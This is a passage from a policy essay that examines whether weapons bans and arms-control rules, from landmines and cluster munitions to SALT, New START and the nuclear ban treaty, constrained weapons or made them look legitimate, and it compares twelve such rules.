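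Cooper adds that as governments and campaigners treated landmines, cluster munitions and small arms as urgent dangers, the much larger trade in aircraft, tanks and missiles came to seem less of a security problem. On this account, the bans constrained a few weapons but helped to legitimize the rest, which is a more ambitious claim than saying that regulating a weapon legitimizes that same weapon.

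The exemption in the cluster munition ban supports Cooper's argument, since it protects weapons that only technically advanced countries can make. Erickson finds a similar pattern across treaties. When powerful states could replace a weapon with better technology, they resisted the treaty less and it was stronger. They didn't have that option with the Arms Trade Treaty, and they weakened its text.

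Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, answers both Cooper and those who think states ban only useless weapons. "Immanent critique" means judging people by the standards they already claim to follow. Armies said they obeyed the laws of war, so campaigners asked them to show in public that mines and cluster munitions could meet those laws. Decisions that officers and diplomats had made among themselves were then debated publicly. Petrova concludes that the resulting bans restrained American policy and made it less legitimate.

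The history of one American weapon supports Petrova. Textron promoted its Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb whose submunitions search for vehicles and switch themselves off if they find none, as a more humane kind of cluster munition. The bomb should have benefited if the ban simply favored high technology, but its submunitions were too many and too light to qualify for the exemption. In 2016, after Saudi Arabia had used the bomb in Yemen, the White House held up further deliveries, although neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia had joined the ban. Textron ended production that year, saying that the political climate had made export approvals hard to get.

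This example doesn't refute Cooper's argument about the wider arms trade, because a ban can hurt one advanced weapon and still make others look more acceptable. But the argument needs evidence that guided weapons would have been less acceptable without the landmine campaign. That seems unlikely, since they had already gained their reputation in the 1991 Gulf War, a year before the campaign began. Governments also had other reasons to sell fighter aircraft after the Cold War, including shrinking orders at home. Cooper explains the bans' success more convincingly than their effect on the rest of the arms trade.

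### Ukraine and the withdrawals

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested whether disapproval of these weapons would last once European governments had a use for them. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024, and some passed through Germany, which had joined the ban. American officials defended the first delivery by saying no more than 2.35 percent of the submunitions would fail to explode, far fewer than in Russian weapons. That rate was more than double the 1 percent the Pentagon had promised in 2008, and President Biden had to waive a legal limit on such exports.

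In late 2024 the Biden administration also sent antipersonnel mines. It called the decision a "limited exception" to its policy and stressed that the mines would stop working when their batteries ran down. This repeated the argument made in 1996, but the government had since spent years avoiding the weapon, and officials evidently still felt they needed to excuse sending it.

In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the geographic limits on American landmines and let senior commanders decide when to use self-deactivating ones. That month the United States voted for the first time against the yearly UN resolution supporting the cluster munition ban. Russia was the only other country to vote against it. In August 2026, according to Handicap International, the State Department told Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine.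 The restraint Petrova described had rested on presidential policy, so a new president could end it without leaving any treaty.

Some countries have also left the bans. Lithuania left the cluster munition ban in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined it. All five then gave notice that they were leaving the landmine ban, citing the threat from Russia, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Including new members such as Lebanon, 162 countries now belong to the landmine ban.

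Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports that the Finnish military wants a million mines from domestic manufacturers, at a planned cost of about 100 million euros, and hopes production will start in 2028. About half a dozen Finnish companies could make them. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Finland and Poland together plan for millions of mines. The countries that left the ban are still bound by the 1996 protocol, and the ministers who proposed leaving promised to keep respecting the laws of war. Former members could therefore call their mines responsible because they followed the regulation that campaigners had rejected.

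Ukraine could not lawfully leave the Mine Ban Treaty while it was at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty. The treaty has no provision for this, and the other members rejected it at their meeting that December. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch had already described Ukraine's earlier plan to withdraw as a "symbolic move to gain political cover." That is probably right, but if Ukraine wanted cover, it still expected some disapproval.

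The first of these withdrawals took effect in the last days of 2025, after nearly all the casualties in the November 2026 report had occurred, so the recent rise in casualties is not evidence that the withdrawals have killed people. Any harm from new Finnish or Polish mines lies in the future, and it will depend on whether those countries lay them and how well they mark and clear them.

The stigma against landmines has lasted best in countries where the security threat has changed least. Every country that left the landmine ban borders Russia or its ally Belarus. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay, so the threat did not make leaving inevitable. The remaining members responded mildly to the withdrawals. Their official report expressed "regret", which New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, complained was too weak. The stigma against poison gas seems stronger,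 since Russia and Ukraine both deny using chemical weapons, while Finland openly looks for companies to make its mines.

The ban has still delayed these countries' return to landmines, because they had destroyed their mines and stopped making them. Finland's parliament voted in June 2025 to leave the ban, but its army will wait until at least 2028 for new mines unless Finland buys them abroad first. Germany, by contrast, dropped the submarine rule within twelve weeks of going to war, because its navy already had the submarines.

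## Did arms control entrench nuclear weapons?

Finland destroyed a million landmines because it had joined a ban, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty that bans them. For half a century before that treaty existed, governments relied almost entirely on regulation, limiting where states could test nuclear weapons, which states could have them and how many missiles could carry them. The United States already had about 28,000 warheads when governments signed the first of these rules in 1963, so arms control did not create the arsenals, though it could have made them harder to give up.

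### The test ban of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in Moscow that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. The three governments had first tried to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven visits a year to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviets offered no more than three.

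The treaty largely ended fallout, which had frightened the public more than anything else about the tests. Open-air explosions had nearly doubled the radioactive carbon in the northern atmosphere, and the level began to fall soon after the treaty. France and China didn't sign and kept testing in the open air, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

The three signatories tested more often after the treaty than before it. They had carried out roughly 575 tests in the previous eighteen years (about 32 a year), and they carried out about 1,200, all underground, over the next 29 years (about 41 a year). The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only on condition that the government keep up an aggressive program of underground tests and maintain its weapons laboratories, and President Kennedy promised the Senate that it would.

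Public protest faded along with the fallout. The historian Paul Boyer described a move from activism to apathy in the years after 1963. Governments did not complete a treaty against all tests until 1996, and it has never taken effect, though only North Korea has openly tested since 1998. American officials have accused China of resuming tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The partial ban probably did delay the full one, because it removed the harm that people could see but barely limited the development of new warheads. However, the alternative in 1963 was no treaty at all, which would have meant more fallout.

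### Five lawful possessors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear weapon before January 1, 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, all members must negotiate in good faith toward ending the arms race and toward disarmament. The treaty set no deadline for either, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so the states without weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

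In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also joined, and sent the warheads on their territory to Russia. Scharre and Lamberth count limits on the spread of nuclear weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, despite some violations. The treaty was only partly responsible, since American guarantees and pressure also kept allies such as South Korea and Taiwan from building a bomb.

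The treaty also helped the five possessors justify keeping their weapons. Tony Blair told Parliament in 2007, while his government was seeking approval to replace Britain's nuclear submarines, that the treaty made Britain's right to nuclear weapons absolutely clear. His claim goes further than the text, which recognizes that the five have the weapons and obliges them to negotiate disarmament. An essay in E-International Relations, by an academic who took part in the campaign for a ban, describes the treaty as an exception to the general disapproval of nuclear weapons, conditional on progress toward disarmament. Officials could then present the weapons as safe in the "right hands" and direct public fear at "rogue" states that wanted their own.

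Blair's argument is a clear example of a government citing a rule as a defense. But Britain had owned nuclear weapons for sixteen years before the treaty, and Israel, India and Pakistan have kept theirs without a treaty permitting it.

### Counting launchers instead of warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with two agreements. One limited missile defenses. The other froze for five years the number of long-range missile launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes on submarines. Each side could use satellites to count the other's launchers, but not the warheads on each missile.

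Both sides were therefore free to put more warheads on each missile. Engineers had developed multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which allowed each warhead on a missile to strike a different target. By the late 1970s, the United States had fitted 550 of its land-based missiles with three warheads each and 496 of its submarine missiles with about ten. Launchers that could once have hit 1,046 separate targets could now hit about 6,610 (550 × 3 + 496 × 10). The Soviet Union followed with larger missiles, some carrying ten warheads.

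This displacement was larger than the switch to heavy cruisers after 1922, but the freeze on launchers did not start it. The United States first tested MIRVs in 1968 and deployed them in 1970, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. The 1972 limit on defenses removed much of that reason, but the program continued. The limit on launchers left the superpowers free to keep developing weapons they already wanted. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side of the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of MIRVs more carefully.

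SALT also helped the Pentagon get money for new weapons. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that his support for the agreements depended on funding for the Trident missile submarine and the B-1 bomber.

### From 70,300 warheads to 12,187

The treaties that followed required cuts. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated 2,692 American and Soviet missiles. START, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under the treaty's counting rules. A second START treaty would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

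The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell 83 percent, from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (*Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025). They point out that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit it to recent agreements.

Even in the 1990s, treaties were only part of the reason nuclear arsenals shrank. The Soviet collapse also contributed, and in 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through matching announcements, without a treaty. The START agreements required both sides to destroy missiles and launchers, but not warheads. Still, they let each side inspect what the other had deployed, which made it easier for each government to cut its forces without fearing that the other wasn't doing the same.

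New START, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. To win votes for it in the Senate, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain and build warheads. Kennedy and Laird had made similar bargains. These bargains are the best evidence that arms control entrenched the weapons, because three times in fifty years an American government accepted a limit and tied it to spending on what the limit still allowed. Congress might have paid for much of this without any treaty, perhaps more generously. But the treaties gave supporters of new weapons a chance to demand spending in return for their votes.

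The United States and Russia have kept funding new nuclear missiles even when the programs have gone badly. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces* that America's next land-based missile, the Sentinel, will cost about 81 percent more than first projected and is at least four years late. Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years behind schedule and has failed most of its test launches.

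### After New START

New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China has about 620 warheads, less than an eighth of either the American or the Russian total, so it has little reason to accept a common limit.

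Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The Arms Control Association notes that their statement contained no steps toward limits on arsenals. It also had no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons but that deep cuts would be hard for him. Xi said that nuclear weapons should eventually be prohibited and destroyed, though China's arsenal is growing. The three leaders could sound responsible without accepting any constraint.

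The number of warheads available for use has risen for nine years in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). It reached about 9,745 in January 2026, roughly 130 more than Kristensen and Korda estimated a year earlier. The world total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads.

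These figures date from before New START expired, so the treaty's end did not cause the increase. Russia and the United States could both deploy more warheads by loading them onto missiles they already have (The Washington Times, 2026). SALT allowed this, but New START prevented it by limiting deployed warheads as well as launchers. If the two countries now add warheads, that will be good evidence that New START was holding them back.

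### Does arms control make possession look responsible?

Some scholars of disarmament think that arms control helped nuclear weapons survive the Cold War. Joelien Pretorius, a South African political scientist, argues that arms control frames nuclear danger as something governments can reduce to an acceptable level with smaller arsenals, lower alert levels and hotlines. Pretorius (2017) adds that arms control would undermine itself if it went very far, because it is based on the idea that nuclear weapons prevent war by deterrence, which works only if enemies believe that a government might use them. Governments must therefore limit the weapons enough that they seem safe, but not so much that the threat stops being credible.

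Sauer and Pretorius (2014), in *Nuclear weapons and the humanitarian approach*, complain that arms control is slow, technical and run by the states that own the weapons, so it rarely excites the public. They describe the disarmament process as stalled from the mid-1990s. They want the debate to start with what a nuclear explosion does to people, which would force the states that have the weapons to justify keeping them. Nick Ritchie, a British scholar, makes the related argument that a government can reduce its warheads and narrow their official role while still treating them as a mark of great-power status. Ritchie thinks disarmament requires changing that belief.

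Defenders of arms control answer that abolition was never an option. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused. Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986, but the talks broke down over American missile defenses. The superpowers did agree a year later to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. Sauer and Pretorius themselves write that abolition remained unthinkable during the Cold War. If that is right, critics have to compare arms control with an unregulated arms race, and by that standard it did well.

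This reply is convincing for the years before 1991. American and Soviet arsenals grew enormously while there were almost no rules, so the two governments did not need a treaty to feel entitled to their weapons. It is less convincing for the 1990s, when the Soviet threat had gone and governments could have aimed for much lower numbers. Instead they extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty without a deadline for disarmament and kept thousands of warheads. But nobody has shown that the nuclear powers would have gone further without arms control, since a government that wanted to keep its weapons could always have justified them by pointing to its rivals.

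### The nuclear taboo

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although no treaty among nuclear-armed states forbids it. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the American political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a stigma that developed against using them. Fear of retaliation can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other, but it is a weaker explanation for restraint in wars where only one side had nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Korea, where it fought to a stalemate, or in Vietnam, where it lost.

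Tannenwald shows that officials felt the pressure early. In March 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, which suggests that it was constraining them. Later leaders accepted the taboo more readily. Sauer and Pretorius cite Robert McNamara, the defense secretary during much of the Vietnam War, who said in the 1980s that he had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons and believed they had followed his advice.

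Skeptics think deterrence still explains most of this restraint. North Korea and North Vietnam had powerful communist allies, so an American nuclear strike could have started a much larger war. Jungles and scattered troops also made poor targets. The political scientist T. V. Paul puts less weight on moral feeling. He argues that restraint served each government's interests, because using the weapons first would damage its reputation and set a precedent that others might follow. Some survey experiments also found that the American public's aversion to using nuclear weapons was weak.

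The Gulf War of 1991 is a better test because Iraq had no ally likely to retaliate. President Bush threatened Saddam Hussein with nuclear weapons if Iraq used chemical or biological ones or set fire to Kuwait's oil installations. A few weeks later, Vice President Dan Quayle said publicly that he could not imagine Bush ordering a nuclear strike. Iraq set the oil wells on fire, and Bush did not carry out the threat. But the coalition was winning easily with conventional weapons, so even a president without scruples about nuclear weapons would have had little reason to use them.

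The two explanations are hard to separate, because a leader who calculates that a nuclear strike would outrage allies and voters is responding to the stigma. Deterrence probably explains most of the restraint between nuclear powers, while stigma explains more of it in wars against countries without the bomb. The taboo covers only the use of nuclear weapons, so a government can accept it fully and still keep thousands of warheads. Many officials say the warheads exist to prevent nuclear war.

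### A ban without the possessors

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) wanted to extend the stigma against using nuclear weapons to possessing them, and it modeled its work on the landmine campaign. According to the E-International Relations essay, ICAN's leaders knew the academic research on how weapons acquire a stigma and deliberately applied it. They brought survivors of nuclear explosions into diplomatic meetings, insisted that there were no safe hands for nuclear weapons, and called governments that relied on an ally's weapons "weasels."

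In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. It forbids members to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host those of another country. For its members, the treaty also settles a question the International Court of Justice left open in 1996, when it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake.

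Seventy-five countries have ratified the treaty and another 26 have signed it, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Austria, Ireland, South Africa and Kazakhstan have joined, but no NATO member and none of the nine nuclear powers has.

Nearly all the ban's members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it changed little in what they could lawfully do. They have no stockpiles to destroy or factories to close. The ban can affect the arsenals only by shaming the states that have them, their allies or their suppliers. Unlike the landmine ban, it is therefore a test of whether stigma can work without a legal duty on anyone who has the weapon.

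The British diplomat John Duncan rejected the comparison with landmines in 2010, long before the treaty existed. He wrote that nuclear deterrence exists to ensure that the weapons are never used and that "there is no read across" from the earlier bans. Borrie quotes Duncan in *Viewing Nuclear Weapons through a Humanitarian Lens* and replies that the importance a government attaches to a weapon should not exempt it from standards that apply to all weapons. This answers the legal point well, but in practice a government that believes its survival depends on a weapon will put up with a great deal of disapproval to keep it.

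Some financial effects can be measured. ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its investments in makers of nuclear weapons. ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX counted 306 financial institutions with substantial investments in such companies in 2022 and 260 in early 2025. The remaining investors held hundreds of billions of dollars in these companies, though most of that money also supports the companies' other business. Losing some shareholders does less damage to a nuclear contractor than losing export approvals did to Textron's cluster bomb business, because the contractor's main customer is its own government.

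The United States behaved as if the treaty might matter. In October 2020, shortly before the treaty gained enough members to take effect, the Trump administration wrote to countries that had ratified it and urged them to withdraw. The administration would have had little reason to do this if it had no concern about stigma.

The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on December 4, 2026. All nine nuclear powers boycotted it, while 46 countries that had not signed the treaty came as observers. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. In the declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). The members also created a UN program to match communities harmed by nuclear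 explosions with offers of help, but they put off a trust fund to pay for it.

ICAN's president, Melissa Parke, credited the conference with influencing two of the nuclear powers that did not attend. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans, and France had expanded its compensation law for test victims. Both governments may have had other reasons, and neither measure affects their current weapons. The Arms Control Association, which supports disarmament, told the delegates that the treaty had reinforced the norms against nuclear use and testing but had not put enough pressure on the nuclear powers. Its *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) urged the delegates to press for a freeze on arsenals and a successor to New START.

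The members asked the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control as they adopt artificial intelligence. This is the kind of request for safer possession that Pretorius criticizes in arms control, yet it came from the states most committed to abolition. They could hardly avoid making it, because the weapons will be dangerous for as long as they exist.

Usable nuclear stockpiles have grown every year since the ban took effect. This counts against relying on stigma alone, although Russia's war in Ukraine and China's nuclear expansion would have increased stockpiles anyway. The ban has also been in force for only five years, and the ban on using poison gas took decades to lead to a ban on owning it.

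## What separates rules that constrained a weapon from rules that licensed it?

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans the weapons outright, but no government has given up a warhead because of it. New START allowed large arsenals, but it may have kept them from growing. So a permissive rule can constrain a weapon more than a ban does. Three scholarly accounts help explain why. All give great weight to military value, but they measure success differently, and none sets out to explain when a rule makes a weapon respectable.

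### Three accounts of success and failure

Watts focuses mainly on six traits of a weapon that affect whether states will accept a rule on it: how effective it is, how new it is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether doctors can treat its wounds by ordinary methods, how much it disrupts the existing military or social order, and how bad its public reputation is. Effectiveness, which includes the ability to reach enemies that other weapons cannot, probably matters most. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons can kill soldiers inside fortifications, and Watts thinks this is largely why a 1980 protocol restricts them only near civilians. By contrast, states readily banned weapons that leave fragments invisible to x-rays, which mostly make a surgeon's work harder.

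Watts finds that states have occasionally accepted limits on widely deployed weapons that they refused to give up. But a state may accept such a limit because it still permits the uses the state cares about. The incendiary protocol, for example, permits an army to burn enemy troops in a bunker, and the army can cite the protocol to justify doing so. A rule accepted for this reason may well license the weapon.

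Crootof (2015) sets a higher standard for success, requiring that states enact a ban and that the ban limit the weapon's use. Four of Crootof's eight factors concern the weapon itself: whether it causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or is ineffective, and whether armies can do the same job by other means. The other four are a clear and narrow prohibition, earlier regulation, public pressure, and commitment from enough states, including those that make or use the weapon. Crootof observes that most failed bans targeted weapons that were extremely effective and, at the time, irreplaceable.

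Scharre and Lamberth summarize this list slightly wrongly. They report that weapons causing unnecessary suffering are more likely to be banned, but Crootof thinks arguing that a weapon causes such suffering adds little, since campaigners say it about almost every weapon. They also report that effectiveness is arguably the most important factor, but Crootof does not weigh the factors against each other and calls states' commitment the best indicator of success. That is probably true but doesn't help much with prediction, because states committed to a ban are the ones most likely to keep it.

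Scharre and Lamberth ask whether a rule restrained what states did. They divide the causes of restraint into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horribleness, which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of instability. Feasibility depends on whether the line is clear, whether armed forces can obey it, whether states can check on each other, and how many of them must cooperate. This division explains why limits on submarine warfare failed, a failure that the weapon's traits alone don't explain. Governments sincerely wanted limits, but they agreed on ones that submarine crews could hardly follow.

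Scharre and Lamberth take their idea of a clear line from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how enemies cooperate without talking. Each side has to guess which limit the other will observe, so they tend to settle on one that stands out to both. "No gas" is such a limit, but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom, and two armies at war are unlikely to answer those questions the same way. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that complete bans usually work better than rules permitting a weapon in some circumstances, and that it hardly matters whether an agreement is legally binding.

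Their summary of past agreements fits this conclusion. They judge all four treaties that ban developing, stockpiling and using a whole class of weapon (biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions) to be generally successful. Of the three rules they class as only regulating use, they count those on submarines and landmines as failures and the one on incendiary weapons as a mixed success. However, much of this pattern depends on how they classify and score each agreement. They class the 1907 rule on undefended towns as a ban, although it let air forces bomb any town with defenses. They also count SALT as a success because it limited launchers, although the number of warheads on those launchers multiplied.

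### Judging a rule by what later law builds on it

When a rule is written before a weapon has seen much use, some international relations scholars judge it over a longer period. They ask whether the rule controlled the weapon and whether later negotiators could build on it.

Early rules could plausibly help campaigners against later, untried weapons. These campaigners have no victims to point to, so they compare the weapon to something people already condemn, as the Red Cross did when it compared lasers to gas. Each earlier rule gives them another comparison. An early rule can also change how governments defend their attacks. When French aircraft bombed German factories in 1915, France justified the attack by saying that the factories made poison gas. Even a weapon's expected value can help the case for a rule, because states may support one that would hurt a rival more than themselves, as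 Britain did in 1907 when it backed a ban on bombing from the air.

This standard is too weak, because almost any rule can meet it. A rule that holds meets it, and so may a rule that collapses, if a court or drafting committee cites it fifty years later. Later law can also adopt what the rule permitted along with what it prohibited. Both people who condemned the bombing of cities and people who carried it out relied on the phrase "military objective".

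A stricter test is whether an early rule led to a tighter one. The ban on exploding bullets did, and so did the ban on using gas, though very slowly. The landmine protocol of 1980 is harder to classify. Crootof cites it as earlier regulation that may have helped the landmine ban, but Scharre and Lamberth say the ban grew out of frustration with the protocol's failure. If they are right, the protocol helped mainly by showing that regulation was not working.

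Drafting seems to matter more for early rules because nobody knows how the weapon will develop. Scharre and Lamberth recommend basing rules on a weapon's purpose instead of its technical details. The 1899 ban on gas shells did not cover gas released from cylinders, whereas the laser protocol covers any laser designed to blind, however it works.

### The cases compared

The table covers twelve rules. The ratings are judgments based on the history, and the outcomes are what happened under each rule, whether or not the rule caused it. A member's rivals are the states whose use of the weapon it has most reason to fear.

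| Rule and its form | Military value | Clear line? | Can others check? | Rivals bound? | Use | Possession | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, 1930 and 1936: conditions on use | High | Partly | Partly | Yes | Limits collapsed in war | Rule set no limit | Weapon became accepted |
| Bombing, 1907 rule and 1923 draft: conditions on use | High | No | Poorly | By the 1907 rule only | Restraint ended in 1940 | No limit | Accepted against "military" targets |
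| Expanding bullets, 1899: ban on use | Moderate | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Rare in war | No limit | Low in war, normal in policing |
| Gas, 1925: ban on use | Disputed | Yes | Use yes, stocks no | Mostly | Rare against enemies who could retaliate | Large stocks | Low |
| Chemical weapons, 1993: ban on use and possession | Disputed | Yes | Yes, by inspection | Mostly | Several serious breaches | Declared stocks destroyed | Very low |
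| Blinding lasers, 1995: ban on use and transfer | Low to moderate | Yes | Partly | Mostly | None known | Not banned, but armies have not fielded them | Low |
| Landmines, 1980 and 1996: conditions on use and design | Moderate to high | No | Poorly | Mostly | Widespread abuse | No limit on totals | Self-destructing mines defended as responsible |
| Landmines, 1997: ban on use and possession | Moderate to high | Yes | Partly | No | Some breaches by members | 55 million destroyed; five members left | Low, but recovering near Russia |
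| Cluster munitions, 2008: ban with exemptions | High | Mostly | Partly | No | None confirmed by members | Most members' stocks destroyed | Low among members |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968: ban for all but five states | Very high | Yes | Yes, for states without the weapons | Mostly | Not covered | Nine owners, fewer than feared | Five owners cite it as a right |
| SALT to New START, 1972–2010: limits on numbers | Very high | Yes | Yes | The two largest owners | Not covered | More warheads at first, then deep cuts | Owners could look responsible |
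| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017: ban on use and possession | Very high | Yes | Untested on an owner | No | No clear effect | No owner has disarmed | Low among members |

Rules with a clear line have better records on use than rules without one, but they also tend to cover weapons that armies needed less. States joined the two bans under the 1980 convention on conventional weapons about as readily as the two sets of limits, probably because the bans took so little away from them. According to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, by July 2024, 120 states had ratified the protocol banning undetectable fragments and 110 the one banning blinding lasers, compared with 116 for the limits on incendiary weapons and 106 for the limits on mines.

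### Do states ban only what they can spare?

Morton Royse wrote in 1928 that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness." Testing this requires knowing how effective the banned weapons were, and experts disagree about the most important case, chemical weapons. Watts holds that they never seemed to offer enough advantage to count as effective. Crootof holds that they have proved useful in many situations and that the success of their ban is an exception to Royse's rule. Scharre and Lamberth point out that merely threatening to use gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. But they also think governments refrained from using gas in the Second World War because they knew it would not change the outcome.

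People infer that gas was a poor weapon partly because armies did not use it. This risks circular reasoning, because the ban may be part of the reason they did not. Officers' plans are better evidence of how useful gas was. Britain planned to gas invading troops, and the United States considered using gas in an invasion of Japan. Gas was apparently useful but not decisive, so the ban is a partial exception to Royse's rule.

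Expanding bullets are another example. Police forces choose them because they stop a person more reliably than ordinary bullets and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. Scharre and Lamberth say this makes the military ban strange, since the extra injury has a purpose. Armies have still mostly kept to the ban for over a century. The American military, which never accepted the 1899 declaration, uses expanding bullets only in narrow cases such as hostage rescue. But an army without them still has ordinary bullets, which supports Crootof's point that a weapon's usefulness matters less when another weapon will do the job.

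Countries can abandon a weapons ban when a threat makes the weapon more valuable to them, as some have done with landmines. Scharre and Lamberth noted in 2022 that Finland and Ukraine had talked of leaving the landmine ban as early as 2014, and suspected that other countries near Russia would question whether international goodwill was worth giving up a useful weapon. Finland and four other countries have since left, and Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty. The mines had changed little, but these countries thought they needed them more, as an account based on desirability would predict.

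The countries most likely to leave the cluster munition ban mostly stayed out from the start, so the fact that only Lithuania has left is weaker evidence than it seems that stigma can restrain the use of even a valuable weapon.

The selection effect works mainly through which states join a ban and which leave. It explains much less of what members do while they belong to it. Finland and Poland, for instance, destroyed mines that they had reason to keep. States can ban a useful weapon, but some may leave the ban when they feel threatened.

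### Does the form of the rule matter when military value is similar?

States banned the use of gas in 1899 and again in 1925, which allows a comparison where the weapon and the form of the rule are nearly the same. The first ban collapsed within a year of the start of the First World War, while the second mostly held between the major powers in Europe, so a simple ban is not enough. Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference by what armies knew. In 1915, as far as anyone knew, gas might have broken the stalemate, and Germany feared that France would get there first. By 1939 everyone knew what gas could and could not do.

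Comparing gas with the bombing of cities is a better test of whether a rule's form matters, because the same governments restrained gas but not bombing in the same war. Scharre and Lamberth argue that bombing cities was largely ineffective and widely hated, so its military value cannot explain why it spread. They attribute the spread to the rule on bombing being vaguer than the rule on gas. A government could also keep gas locked in depots under central control, whereas bomber crews flew every night and made their own mistakes.

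This is a good argument about how restraint broke down, but it compares gas with only one use of the bomber. Air forces needed bombers to attack ships, bridges and armies, and no government would have left them all unused. The only rule as simple as "no gas" would have been "no bombers," which states had refused because bombers were so useful. The form of a rule therefore depends partly on the weapon's military value. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that outright bans on submarines and aircraft might have succeeded where limits on their use failed. That is possible, but no major power voluntarily tried such a ban.

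The landmine rules come closest to holding a weapon's military value constant, and there the ban led states to destroy their stockpiles while the regulation didn't. Whether a rule bans a weapon or regulates it therefore seems to matter a good deal for what states own. It matters somewhat for what they do in war, mainly because bans tend to have clearer lines. Its effect on whether people accept a weapon is still mostly guesswork, since nobody measured opinion before and after most of these rules.

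### Five questions to ask of a safety rule

The comparison suggests five questions that could help predict whether a safety rule will constrain an activity or license it. None of the scholars above proposes them as a test. They are an inference from twelve rules, several of which cover the same weapon, and the evidence is much better for some questions than for others.

A rule that doesn't name conditions under which an activity must stop can change how people carry it out but not whether they do. There is moderate support for treating such conditions as a minimum requirement, but they are not enough on their own. The submarine rule and the 1923 draft on bombing both included them, and neither restrained anyone for long once stopping meant giving up most of the weapon's usefulness.

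The best-supported difference is whether outsiders can tell when a rule has been broken. Enemies could tell whether an army had used gas, and satellites could count missile silos, but nobody could say exactly when bombing near a city became bombing of the city. Crootof expects the same difficulty with autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Reports conflict even on how much a South Korean sentry robot can do by itself. However, a rule that is easy to check can still limit the wrong thing. SALT's limits were easy to check, and both superpowers built thousands of warheads without breaking them.

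The evidence is mixed on whether a rule constrains a weapon better when someone other than the regulated party judges compliance. British arms sales to Saudi Arabia slowed only when a court reviewed the ministers' reasoning, and American presidents have dropped their own government's limits on mines and cluster munitions. But the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers have lasted without inspectors. An outside judge probably matters most when a rule calls for judgment, such as whether a risk is "clear" or civilian harm "excessive," and least when anyone can recognize a violation.

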